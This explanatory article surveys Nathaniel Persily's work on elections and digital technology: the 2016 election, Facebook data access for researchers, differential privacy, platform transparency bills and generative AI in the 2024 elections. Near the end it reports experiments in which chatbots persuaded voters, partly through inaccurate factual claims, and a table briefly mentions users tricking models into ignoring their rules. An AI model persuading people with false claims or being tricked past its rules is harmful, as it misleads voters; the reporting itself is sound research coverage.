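# Nathaniel Persily on AI, elections and threats to democratic integrity

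## From election law to the internet: Persily's account of the 2016 election

Nathaniel Persily is an American scholar of law and politics who studies elections and how digital technology affects them. He earned a law degree at Stanford in 1998 and a doctorate in political science at Berkeley in 2002. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania and at Columbia before joining the Stanford law faculty in 2013. His first field was the "law of democracy," which covers voting rights, political parties, campaign finance, redistricting and the running of elections.

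Much of that work was practical. When a state's politicians cannot agree on new electoral districts, a court may appoint an outside expert to draw them. Persily has done this work for seven states, including Georgia, New York and Pennsylvania, according to Stanford Law School's *Nathaniel Persily* page. He was also senior research director of the Presidential Commission on Election Administration in 2013 and 2014.

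Persily turned to the internet when he moved to Stanford. He recalls in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Profile* that people still widely thought of the internet as a "liberation technology" at that time, and that the 2016 election ended that view. He later co-directed the center, which closed under that name in September 2025 and continues its work as the Tech Impact and Policy Center. He now co-directs the Stanford AI Governance Lab and the Stanford Law AI Initiative, which coordinates the law school's research and teaching on AI. He writes mostly about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, but he formed the views he brings to it while trying to explain 2016.

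### The campaign that broke the categories

Persily (2017) set out that explanation in "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?", a widely cited essay in *The 2016 U.S. Election*, a group of articles in the *Journal of Democracy*. The essay opens with the story a writer might have drafted before the votes came in. In that story, Hillary Clinton has won by improving on Barack Obama's methods, above all microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups chosen by their personal data. Its lesson is that old-fashioned electioneering and new technology work well together.

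Instead, Persily argued, an explosion of political messages from people and machines outside any campaign wrecked the distinctions that observers relied on, between insider and outsider, news and entertainment, advertising and press coverage, and domestic and foreign. He gave the example of Breitbart, a website whose chairman was also Donald Trump's chief strategist. Trump passed its articles on to millions of Twitter followers, and his tweets then appeared on cable channels, including RT, which the Russian government funds. A lawyer would want to know which parts of this were campaign spending, journalism or foreign interference, because American election law treats the three very differently.

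The official Trump campaign was more capable than its reputation suggested. It spent less than Clinton's overall but more on Facebook. Staff from Google, Facebook and Twitter worked in its digital headquarters in San Antonio and suggested ways to spend its money. A Facebook Live broadcast of the third debate drew more than nine million viewers and $9 million in donations. The microtargeting firm Cambridge Analytica said that the campaign had targeted 13.5 million persuadable voters in sixteen states. The campaign also sent messages meant to discourage some Clinton supporters from voting. Cambridge Analytica became notorious for building psychological profiles from Facebook data, but Persily doubted that the profiles mattered, because the firm seems to have relied on more ordinary information when it placed the ads.

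### Had the parties and the press already lost their power?

Persily's central claim is that a campaign like Trump's could succeed only because the mainstream media and the party organizations "had already lost most of their power". The internet sped up that decline but did not start it. Populist nationalism filled the gap, unfiltered by editors or party officials, and it suited a medium where content spreads when people feel moved to share it. He saw the same pattern in Italy's Five Star Movement, in Rodrigo Duterte's online supporters in the Philippines, in Narendra Modi's following in India and in the Brexit referendum, where Leave supporters outnumbered their opponents on Twitter by seven to one.

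Some of his own evidence seems to conflict with this claim. Trump's tweets had much of their effect through the old media. Persily cites research by Chris Wells and colleagues, who found that retweets of Trump predicted more news stories about him and that he tweeted more when coverage was low, as if to win it back. Trump received roughly $2 billion worth of free coverage during the primaries. The Republican Party, supposedly no longer powerful, gave him a data operation it had invested in heavily since 2012. The press and the party still had reach and resources, but they had lost the ability to decide who counted as a serious candidate. The claim is much more convincing if "power" means that ability.

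Persily's selection of foreign examples is also a problem, because all of them are movements on the rise. He did not look at countries where parties had decayed and online populists still failed, or where strong parties kept them out. A claim that something could *only* have happened because of institutional decline needs such comparisons. His reading of 2016 is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it.

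### False stories, bots and Russian trolls

The part of the essay that drew the most attention is about disinformation, which is false content spread by someone who knows it is false. Persily used the looser term of the time, "fake news", and divided it into satire, stories made for profit, political propaganda and reckless reporting. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles published such stories for profit. They ran many of the town's roughly 140 websites about American politics, found that made-up pro-Trump stories drew the most visitors, and earned money from the ads Google placed beside the stories. One story, which claimed that Clinton would be indicted over her emails, received more than 140,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook.

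The best-known figure came from BuzzFeed, whose reporters counted 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook for the twenty most successful false election stories in the last three months of the campaign, more than for the top twenty from mainstream outlets. The figure sounds worse than it is, because a few enthusiasts can produce a great deal of engagement and comparing only the top twenty stories leaves out the rest of what mainstream outlets published.

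The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow gave the strongest reason to think that false stories had little effect. They collected 156 popular ones and estimated that the average headline reached 1.2 percent of the US population. They then surveyed people about false headlines that had circulated and others that the researchers had invented. About 8 percent of respondents said they had seen and believed the circulated headlines, and about the same share said so of the invented ones. These answers are therefore poor evidence that people saw the circulated headlines, let alone that the headlines changed their minds. Allcott and Gentzkow calculated that a single false article would have needed the persuasive force of 36 television campaign ads to change the result.

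Persily reported all this fairly and then answered that persuasion is not the only harm. He argued that false stories can also make voters cynical enough to stay home and can bury real information in a "blanket of fog". He may be right, but he offered no measurement of these other harms, whereas Allcott and Gentzkow tried to measure persuasion.

Bots, which are accounts run by software, raised similar difficulties. Persily's *Comprehensive Endnotes* (2017) credits Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara with the estimate that bots produced about a fifth of election tweets between mid-September and late October 2016. During the final debate, pro-Trump bots posted seven times as much as pro-Clinton bots. These figures don't measure how many people read the posts. The bots also mattered to Persily because nobody could tell who ran them or from which country.

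US intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that Russia had used state media and paid "trolls", people who post under false identities, to damage Clinton. Persily accepted the finding but did not make it the center of his account. In a Washington Post interview quoted in Democracy Digest's *Can democracy survive the Internet?*, he called Russian interference "the shiny object" and said the problem was bigger than that.

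Persily was more concerned about platforms, companies such as Facebook or YouTube that host and rank what their users post. They had replaced parties and newspapers as political intermediaries, though they weren't designed for that role. Search engines make money by showing relevant results and social networks by keeping users engaged, and an outrageous lie can serve either purpose.

### Six stresses and seven remedies

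In 2018 Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, convened a commission on elections in the digital age, with Persily among its members. His framing paper for it, Persily (2019), in *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy*, is more careful than the essay. He warned against blaming the internet for old troubles ("hate speech is as old as speech") and tried to isolate what was new. He found six features that strain democracy:

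- **Velocity.** An election happens on a fixed day, so a lie released just before it can do its work before anyone rebuts it.
- **Virality.** Popularity decides what people see, and outrage is popular.
- **Anonymity.** It protects dissidents, and it also hides trolls, bots and foreign agents.
- **Homophily.** People with extreme views can find one another easily.
- **Monopoly.** Google's and Facebook's rules on speech can matter more than the law does.
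- **Sovereignty.** Foreigners can campaign in another country without leaving home.

The remedies all begin with D, and Persily attached a cost or a doubt to most of them.

| Remedy | How it works | A case from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The platform removes posts or accounts | Most platform rules would be unconstitutional if the US government enacted them |
| Demotion | The post stays up but fewer people see it | Facebook cut the reach of stories that fact-checkers judged false by 80 percent |
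| Disclosure | Users learn who is speaking, or that a claim is in dispute | Facebook's "disputed" flag increased engagement with false stories |
| Delay | Sharing slows down | The founder of Google News proposed that software spot fast-rising political stories and hold them for human review |
| Dilution and diversion | Better material crowds out the bad, or users get a nudge toward it | YouTube steered people who searched for ISIS propaganda to other videos |
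| Deterrence | Bad actors pay a price | The Veles sites disappeared after Google and Facebook cut off their advertising |
| Digital literacy | Users learn to judge sources | School lessons miss older users, who seem more prone to spread false content |

In 2017 Persily described the "disputed" flag, a form of disclosure, as Facebook's new answer to false stories, and complained mainly that it would come too late. Two years later he reported that the flag had backfired by drawing attention to the stories it marked and leading users to trust unmarked stories that might be just as false. Facebook replaced it with links to related articles.

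He also became less sure that the internet creates echo chambers. In his 2017 essay, he said plainly that it leads to bubbles that shelter people from opposing views. By 2019 he thought the evidence gave "mixed support (at most)" to the strong version of this claim. News of any kind made up about 4 percent of the average Facebook user's feed, by the company's own figures. People's online circles were about as politically mixed as their offline ones, and often more so, because they included old classmates and distant relatives. Mainstream sources remained far more popular than extremist ones. He still worried about the minority who seek out extreme groups and harden their views inside them.

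The paper also gives Persily's early view of deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. He expected the fakes themselves to do harm, but thought the doubt they cast on authentic footage would do more. Trump had already suggested that the *Access Hollywood* tape, a genuine recording, was fake. At the time, though, Persily thought cruder tricks were more dangerous, such as speeding up a clip or passing off an old photograph as new. He estimated that in perhaps five years nobody would be able to tell real video from artificial.

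### The Commission, and the case against the platforms

*Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020), the Kofi Annan Commission's report, gives an account of causes close to Persily's. Annan died before the Commission began work, and Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired it. The commissioners found that extreme polarization, distrust and partisan media existed before social media, which made polarization worse but did not cause it on a large scale. Disinformation does more harm to democracies that are already divided and distrustful, and the commissioners thought newer democracies in the Global South were the most exposed.

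The commissioners, including Persily, were much harsher on the companies than he had been in 2017, when he wrote that the platforms "stumbled into the darkness of politics". They charged that the large platforms let hate speech and disinformation go viral, denied evidence of harm and ran smear campaigns against their critics.

The harsher view has some merit. The Macedonian sites depended on advertising placed by Google and closed when Google stopped placing it, so company policy affected the supply of false stories. But as Persily pointed out in his 2019 paper, the same rumors and attacks had spread through WhatsApp in Brazil, Mexico and India. Facebook owns WhatsApp, but the messages are encrypted and pass from person to person without a ranked feed, so Facebook's algorithm cannot fully explain the problem.

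The Commission's first recommendations were for the people who run elections. It proposed an index of the most vulnerable elections and standing teams of cybersecurity experts whom election authorities could call in at short notice. It said candidates and parties should sign pledges not to use stolen data, deepfakes or cruder fakes. It also wanted democratic governments to agree on an international convention distinguishing legitimate cross-border help from unlawful meddling, and to treat electronic voting technology as critical infrastructure. Further recommendations addressed governments and platforms. Most of the early recommendations don't require anyone to decide which posts are true, so they avoid the hardest problem in Persily's list of remedies, though the pledges would rely on voluntary compliance.

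### What later research changed

Persily and the political scientist Joshua Tucker then edited *Social Media and Democracy* (2020), a survey of what researchers knew about disinformation, hate speech, polarization, political advertising and the changing media. They put chapters on policy beside the empirical ones so that lawmakers would see the evidence and researchers would see what lawmakers were debating. The book ends with a call for access to the platforms' data.

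Two later studies that Persily co-wrote, both listed on Stanford University's *Nathaniel Persily* page, bear directly on the earlier work. The first, published in *Nature* in 2023, challenges the advice many digital literacy programs give to look up doubtful stories. Across five experiments, people who searched online to check false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which tends to happen when few reliable sources have covered an invented event.

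In the second, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, Persily and his co-authors combined surveys with Twitter data on 139 viral news articles to estimate how many users both saw a story and were likely to believe it. False stories reached people of all political views, but those inclined to believe them held more extreme views and tended to see them earlier than other users. A reassuringly low average exposure, such as Allcott and Gentzkow's 1.2 percent for 2016, can therefore hide a small group that suffers most of the harm. In simulations, the measures platforms commonly use reduced exposure in that group only modestly, and hardly at all unless they came soon after a story began to spread. This supports what Persily had suspected about fact-checks in 2017. It does not settle the argument about the 2016 election, because the study estimated belief rather than its effect on voting, and nobody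 has shown how many people, if any, stayed home that year because of what they read.

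## Getting platform data to researchers: Social Science One and the bill that followed

Outside researchers could not settle the arguments about 2016 partly because Facebook held the best evidence. Its staff could look up which kinds of users had seen a false story, but almost nobody else could. Persily therefore sought data access, which lets outside researchers study a platform's internal data. He first tried to get it by agreement with Facebook, and when that disappointed him, he drafted a law to require it.

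### The agreement with Facebook

Persily and Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, founded Social Science One in 2018 to run the agreement. They designed it days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. An academic had collected Facebook users' data and passed it to the firm, in breach of his agreement with Facebook.

King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, described a standoff. Companies let employees and consultants see everything but controlled what they published, while outside academics could publish freely but saw little. No company would give one person both full access and freedom to publish, so King and Persily gave each to a different group. The arrangement with Facebook had five steps:

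1. Facebook, the funders and Social Science One agreed on a broad topic, the effect of social media on democracy and elections.
2. A commission of senior academics, with King and Persily as chairs, found out what data the company held. Members who saw confidential material signed nondisclosure agreements and gave up the right to publish from it.
3. The commission picked questions that the data could answer and invited proposals.
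4. Outside academics applied, with approval from their universities' ethics boards. Peer reviewers and ethicists assessed the proposals, and the commission made the final choice.
5. The winners analyzed the data, mostly on secure servers, and could publish without Facebook's approval. Facebook (2020) kept only a limited review to catch leaks of confidential or user data.

Eight foundations with differing politics paid for the research. They pooled their money so that no donor could back only the studies it liked. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit in New York, handled the grants.

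Facebook still had a good deal of influence. It helped appoint the chairs, could reject the topic, and could block a project that threatened its trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit. Facebook said the research would be "entirely prospective," which ruled out an inquiry into 2016. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission could say so publicly but could not make the company hand anything over.

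### Twenty months instead of two

King and Persily expected the data to take about two months. They wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it took twenty, most of which they spent negotiating with Facebook over privacy.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, complained to US and European regulators within weeks of the launch that the project inherently violated users' privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's lawyers sometimes argued that European privacy law and the company's agreement with the FTC barred researchers from analyzing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed. They thought it was enough to release only totals for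 each link, vet the researchers and audit their work, but they admitted that they would not have to pay if a court disagreed with them.

The pressure came from privacy specialists as well as Facebook's lawyers. The company had first planned to use k-anonymity, which releases a figure only if it covers some minimum number of people. Kifer, Messing and colleagues, several of whom advised Facebook on the release, write in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) that privacy specialists objected because this method offered no real guarantee.

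In August 2019 the foundations warned that they would start winding down the project unless Facebook delivered the data by the end of September. The full dataset arrived in February 2020. It covered 38 million web links that users had publicly shared about 100 or more times between January 2017 and July 2019. It gave the number of people who had viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link, broken down by month, country, age and gender, and for Americans by political leaning.

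### Why the noise hid rare links

All these counts contained deliberate errors. An exact count can reveal more than it seems to: if someone knows that eleven people in a group of twelve viewed a link, the group's exact total gives away the twelfth. Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to statistics so that no one can tell whether a given person is in the data. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include one person's records. A release method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

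Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) gives ε = 0.349 and δ = 0.00001 for the column of views. Adding one person's viewing history can therefore raise the probability of any result to at most about 1.42 times its original value, plus 0.00001.

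They also report the size of the noise from the dataset's codebook. Facebook drew it from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2,228 views, so about 95 percent of the published figures fall within 4,400 of the truth. The effect depends on how many views there were to begin with:

| True views in one row | Where the published figure will usually fall | Standard deviation of the noise as a share of the true figure |
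|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 995,600 to 1,004,400 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5,600 to 14,400 | 22% |
| 500 | −3,900 to 4,900 | 446% |

A row with 500 true views has about a 41 percent chance of showing a negative number. Facebook left these impossible values in because rounding them up to zero would have made every average too high.

The problem is worse in practice because each row covers only one link in one month for one narrow group of users. To find a link's total US views for a month, a researcher has to add up 126 rows, which increases the noise to about 25,000 views. That hardly matters for a link with five million views, but it hides the count for a link with five thousand. Combining many links helps because their random errors partly cancel out. Ten thousand links with five thousand views each total 50 million views, with noise of about 2.5 million, or 5 percent.

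The noise had to be this large because Facebook wanted to hide a heavy user's entire history. It chose a level that would protect 99 percent of users, and the user at that cutoff had contributed 51,914 views. By the same formula, noise of about 10 views would have hidden any single view.

King and Persily said that in most situations the noisy data would be as useful as a large sample. This is fair for broad averages if researchers correct for the noise. Evans and King (2022) showed in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that ordinary methods could shrink, exaggerate or reverse a relationship, and they supplied a correction. But no correction can recover the audience of a single obscure link, and a disinformation campaign may consist of such links.

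The blog Political Data Science (2020) called the dataset "more or less useless" and accused Facebook of using privacy as a pretext. The example of the group of twelve disproves its argument that a count without names cannot expose anyone. It made a stronger case by noting that CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, gave exact counts for public posts and sometimes the names of people who had reacted to them. The dataset also counted only the first time a user liked or shared a link, which hid the hyperactive accounts that researchers of manipulation most want to find.

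Researchers adapted by studying popular sources. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) started from the most-viewed 1 percent of websites, partly because the noise made data on the rest mostly unusable. They followed 1,231 news sites over four years and found two periods when liberals' and conservatives' news diets moved apart and the quality of the news fell. Both periods coincided with major changes to Facebook's feed. The study is useful on a question Persily cares about, but it could not have tracked a small hoax from user to user.

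### The missing half

On September 10, 2021, Facebook disclosed that it had mistakenly left out of the US data everyone whose political leaning the company could not detect, about half of its American users. Persily later told the Senate that the error had omitted about a third of the US population. The two figures are compatible because many Americans don't use Facebook.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis in an addendum to their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. They had estimated from the faulty data that false news sites received 10 percent of clicks on links in December 2018, and the corrected data lowered that estimate to 7 percent. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against any suspicion that the company had doctored the figures. A separate sample of internet users gave an estimate of only 2.5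 percent. Most of the gap came from the rule that a link needed about 100 public shares to get into the dataset, because people share false stories publicly more often than other links with similar traffic.

Outsiders had used the data for more than a year before anyone disclosed the omission. Senior academics were supposed to vouch for the data under the two-group model, but that safeguard failed.

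### From persuasion to compulsion

Persily resigned from Social Science One in 2020, according to Just Security's *Dawning Digital Data Access via New EU Law* (2022). He and King had already asked regulators that February to consider making platforms share data. He made the case for requiring this most fully in written testimony for a Senate hearing in May 2022, *Platform Transparency*. He argued that a company that shares data risks fines, lawsuits and embarrassing findings and gains little in return, so without a legal duty, companies "will always perceive the costs of granting access as exceeding the benefits".

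One troubled project is weak evidence for "always," and Persily acknowledged exceptions. Twitter gave academics broad access, Facebook promoted CrowdTangle, and a second group of academics worked with Facebook on large experiments during the 2020 election. Later events mostly supported his claim. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. The 2020 experiments produced important results, but Fraxanet and colleagues note that Facebook made emergency changes to its feed during one of them, which critics think may have affected the findings.

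He also argued that Congress needed the data before it could regulate anything else, because only the companies had the evidence to settle disputes about harmful content. Critics counted the harmful posts on a platform, while its defenders replied that such posts made up a tiny share of what the average user saw. Most academic studies suggested that people more often went looking for extreme material than had it pushed on them by algorithms, though many people believed the reverse.

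In October 2021, Persily set out *A Proposal for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, along with the text of a bill, the *Platform Transparency and Accountability Act*. He wanted researchers who had not been chosen by a platform to be able to analyze the same data as its own staff, in a secure setting. The bill covered platforms with more than 40 million monthly US users, a threshold low enough to include TikTok. A new division of the FTC would approve researchers and projects, perhaps with help from the National Science Foundation.

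The data would stay with the company, in a form that could not reasonably identify anyone. Persily wanted the company to record every keystroke the researchers made. Researchers would have to show their results to the company twenty working days before publication, and the company could object on privacy or other legal grounds. The FTC would decide any dispute, so the company would have no veto.

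### What the Senate bill changed

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, were already working on a bill of their own. Portman called Persily "an important partner in this work" at an October 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. That December they released a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which would require platforms to share data with approved researchers. Senators introduced the bill in December 2022 and reintroduced it, with minor changes, in June 2023, as Perrino (2023) recounts in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*.

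PATA has three main parts, which Persily compared to the legs of a stool. The first would require platforms to publish information about their most widely shared content and about their advertisements, including who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Platforms would also have to summarize what goes into their algorithms and what those algorithms are designed to maximize. The second would give approved researchers access to internal data. The National Science Foundation would review their proposals, and the FTC would set the privacy rules.

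The third part protects researchers who scrape public data, which means collecting it from web pages, usually with software. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to install a browser plug-in that recorded the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but the agency replied that the settlement did not require it to do so. Persily's own draft would have protected scrapers from lawsuits and prosecution, but he conceded that it would not have stopped Facebook from disabling the accounts.

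The drafts differed most on penalties. Persily proposed a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which would hardly matter to a company of Facebook's size unless there were many violations. According to TechYes (2021), the senators' 2021 draft would remove Section 230 immunity from a platform that refused data to an approved project. Section 230 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Losing that protection would threaten a platform's whole business, so a regulator might hesitate to impose the penalty over one withheld dataset.

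### Objections

After Cambridge Analytica, the obvious worry was that another academic would misuse the data. Persily answered that the companies already collect and analyze it, and asked whether their employees should be the only ones to learn from it. He added that researchers need to know about large groups rather than individuals, and that anyone who tries to identify a user should face criminal charges. The threat of charges would deter misuse, but differential privacy, which adds noise to the data, protects people even from a dishonest researcher. Persily would encourage it only where it doesn't degrade the research, so his proposal would give researchers better data but require the public to trust them more.

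Persily rejected keeping the data on government servers, because police and intelligence agencies might one day want it. His draft also barred government employees from becoming approved researchers unless they worked at a university. But it let the new FTC division "inspect data" that platforms were making available, without spelling out the limits of that power.

*Imperfect Legislative Solutions for Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised two further objections. First, PATA may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Persily's testimony doesn't fully answer this legal objection. He said that disclosure should appeal to both parties because it would expose unfair censorship as readily as harmful content. Portman said that any law had to respect the First Amendment. The risk is greatest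 for the public reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring a company to give researchers a table of view counts is easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to take a public position.

R Street also objected that competitors could exploit what platforms revealed about their ads and algorithms. Portman accepted that algorithms are proprietary but said Congress had to "look under the hood" before it could regulate them properly. PATA would require only a summary of an algorithm's inputs and goals, which should limit what competitors could exploit. Persily's draft went further in one respect, since researchers would also learn how the company had collected and processed the data.

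### Europe went first

The 2023 bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and PATA is still not law in late 2026. Persily had warned the Senate that Europe would act if the United States did not, and by the end of 2022 the EU's Digital Services Act was in force. Its Article 40 gives approved researchers a right to internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

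| | Persily's draft (2021) | PATA | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves projects | The FTC, which may delegate the task | The National Science Foundation | The regulator in the platform's home country within the EU |
| Who can apply | University researchers | University researchers, and in the later bill nonprofit researchers too | Members of research organizations without commercial interests |
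| Penalty for platforms | Up to $10,000 per violation | Loss of Section 230 immunity in the 2021 draft | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue |

The European right is narrower, covering only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or on the steps platforms take against them. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A separate clause gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public.

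The right to internal data took effect only in October 2025, after the European Commission wrote the detailed rules. That December the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The legal duty alone had not made X cooperate, but the Commission could fine the company, a power Social Science One never had.

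## Generative AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026: deepfakes, panic and distrust

By the time Europe had its data law, public worry had shifted from the content platforms spread to the content AI could create. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and as the 2024 presidential election approached, about four in five Americans worried that AI would be used for election misinformation. Persily took AI fakes seriously, but he came to think that alarm about them did more harm than the fakes themselves.

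He gave an early diagnosis in *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, slides he prepared for state legislators in January 2024. His answer to the question of how AI might affect elections began "We don't really know". His guess was that AI would strengthen social media and everyone who already used it, for good or ill, and would still matter less than larger social and political forces. He then compared the problems of the two technologies:

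| Problem | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Platforms distribute and amplify it | Software generates it |
| Manipulation | Advertising, microtargeting and echo chambers | The same, but cheaper and more precise |
| Privacy | Platforms mine their users' data | Users, including governments, mine data about the population |
| Bias | Hate speech and slanted newsfeeds | Slanted output, and users who trick a model into ignoring its rules |
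| Corporate power | A few companies control information and advertising | A few companies build the leading models, though anyone can download and adapt "open" ones |

Much of Persily's argument rests on the idea that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce, but that disinformation still needs an audience. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*, a podcast recorded after the 2024 election, he compared an unseen deepfake to a tree that falls in a forest with nobody around.

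### Panic as the bigger problem

Persily (2024) developed the argument in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, an essay published six weeks before the vote. He started from a maxim he has repeated many times since, that AI amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors to achieve the goals they have always had. As an example of bad actors, he gave foreign intelligence officers who once lacked staff fluent in a country's language and can now produce propaganda that reads like a native's. His example of a good actor was a challenger with little money, who can compete with a rich incumbent by using AI to create advertisements, a jingle and a team of artificial "volunteers" to talk to voters. On this view, the effect of AI on an election depends mostly on which actors are already involved and what they are trying to do.

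Thousands of deepfakes about the 2024 presidential race already existed, and surveys showed that most Americans expected AI disinformation to decide the result. Persily thought this expectation was wrong and harmful. People who expect fakes everywhere stop trusting authentic material, and he judged that a general loss of trust harms a democracy more than an occasional deepfake does. "AI panic is itself a democracy problem," he told a Harvard panel that year, according to the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). He added that deepfakes were rare but the media could greatly expand their reach by covering them.

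Experiments support part of this. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but did not help them spot altered ones. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to a British sample. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Some evidence also suggests that the media feed the worry. Before the 2024 election, Americans who consumed more news, especially on television, tended to be more concerned about AI misinformation, but concern had no clear link to whether people had used tools like ChatGPT.

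The claim that panic did *more* harm than the fakes is much harder to defend, because Persily measured neither harm. His own slides also weaken the claim, since in them he told the legislators that distrust was already "deeply rooted" and that AI's independent effect was unclear. Deep distrust would make the effect of a year of worried news stories about AI just as hard to isolate as the effect of AI itself.

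### When politicians call the truth fake

Persily worries most about distrust that politicians can exploit. The liar's dividend is what a person gains by calling authentic evidence fake to escape blame. He said in the podcast that deepfakes had changed few minds in 2024 and that he had more often seen politicians "disclaiming true stuff as being fake". When the host suggested that a more skeptical public might be a good thing, Persily disagreed, because most of what people encounter in daily life is true. Someone who doubts all of it will be wrong more often, find it harder to make decisions, and probably fall back on a few sources that their own side trusts. Democrats and Republicans then have no shared authority to settle disputes.

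The best-known case of 2024 fits the definition only loosely, because Donald Trump was attacking an opponent rather than trying to escape blame. In August he claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at a Detroit airport. The lie was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. Believers pointed out that the crowd did not appear in a reflection on the side of Harris's plane, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd. It would be much harder to prove that a secret recording of two people in a room was real.

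In "The Liar's Dividend", published in the *American Political Science Review*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the dividend exists through five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched video of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed his opponents for the story and called on his supporters to rally. Others saw an apology or no response.

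Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports but did little against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

These results only partly support Persily. Politicians do benefit from falsely calling real stories fake, but the benefit was clearest for text, where the tactic is as old as newspapers and doesn't require AI. The finding on media trust also weakens his case, since damage to trust is his main reason for ranking false denials above deepfakes. He could reasonably answer that one denial in a survey can't show the effect of years of them. He could also argue that the researchers ran the experiments too early, before convincing AI video was widely available, when most viewers had good reason to believe what they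 saw on film. Video may be easier to dismiss as fake now, and repeating the experiments would be one of the most useful tests of his argument.

### Did AI change anything in 2024?

Persily gives two possible reasons to fear synthetic media, as quoted by Stanford Law School: it might be "uniquely persuasive", or it might reach an audience that other material can't. The 2024 elections gave little support to either. He told a seminar in December 2025 that deepfakes had mostly been satirical, with little evidence that they confused voters, according to *Election Administration, 2024 to 2026*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

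Others reached the same view independently. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. They argued that it is hard to change many people's votes by any method or to get messages to their intended audience, and that targeting with AI adds little. They also saw the alarm as part of a long cycle of panics about new technology, which is close to Persily's own complaint.

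All of this evidence is about fakes that somebody noticed. Meta reported its own figure, and it had shut down CrowdTangle less than three months before the election. The lack of a known effect is therefore weaker evidence that the fakes did no harm than it would be if researchers had the access to platform data that Persily argued for. Even a small effect could have mattered, because he estimated that about 230,000 votes in the swing states decided the presidency, which is roughly 0.15 percent of all the votes cast.

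### Chatbots that argue

The most serious challenge to the reassuring view comes from experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which voters discussed an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 vote. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for video ads. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, and opposition voters there moved by about ten points.

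A study that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* the same day was far larger, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points on average, and 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It worked mostly by filling its answers with factual claims, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. In his slides, Persily expected AI to manipulate people with "greater precision, lower cost". The cost has certainly fallen, but his concern about greater precision seems to have been misplaced.

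More recently, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended the claim from what people think to what they do.

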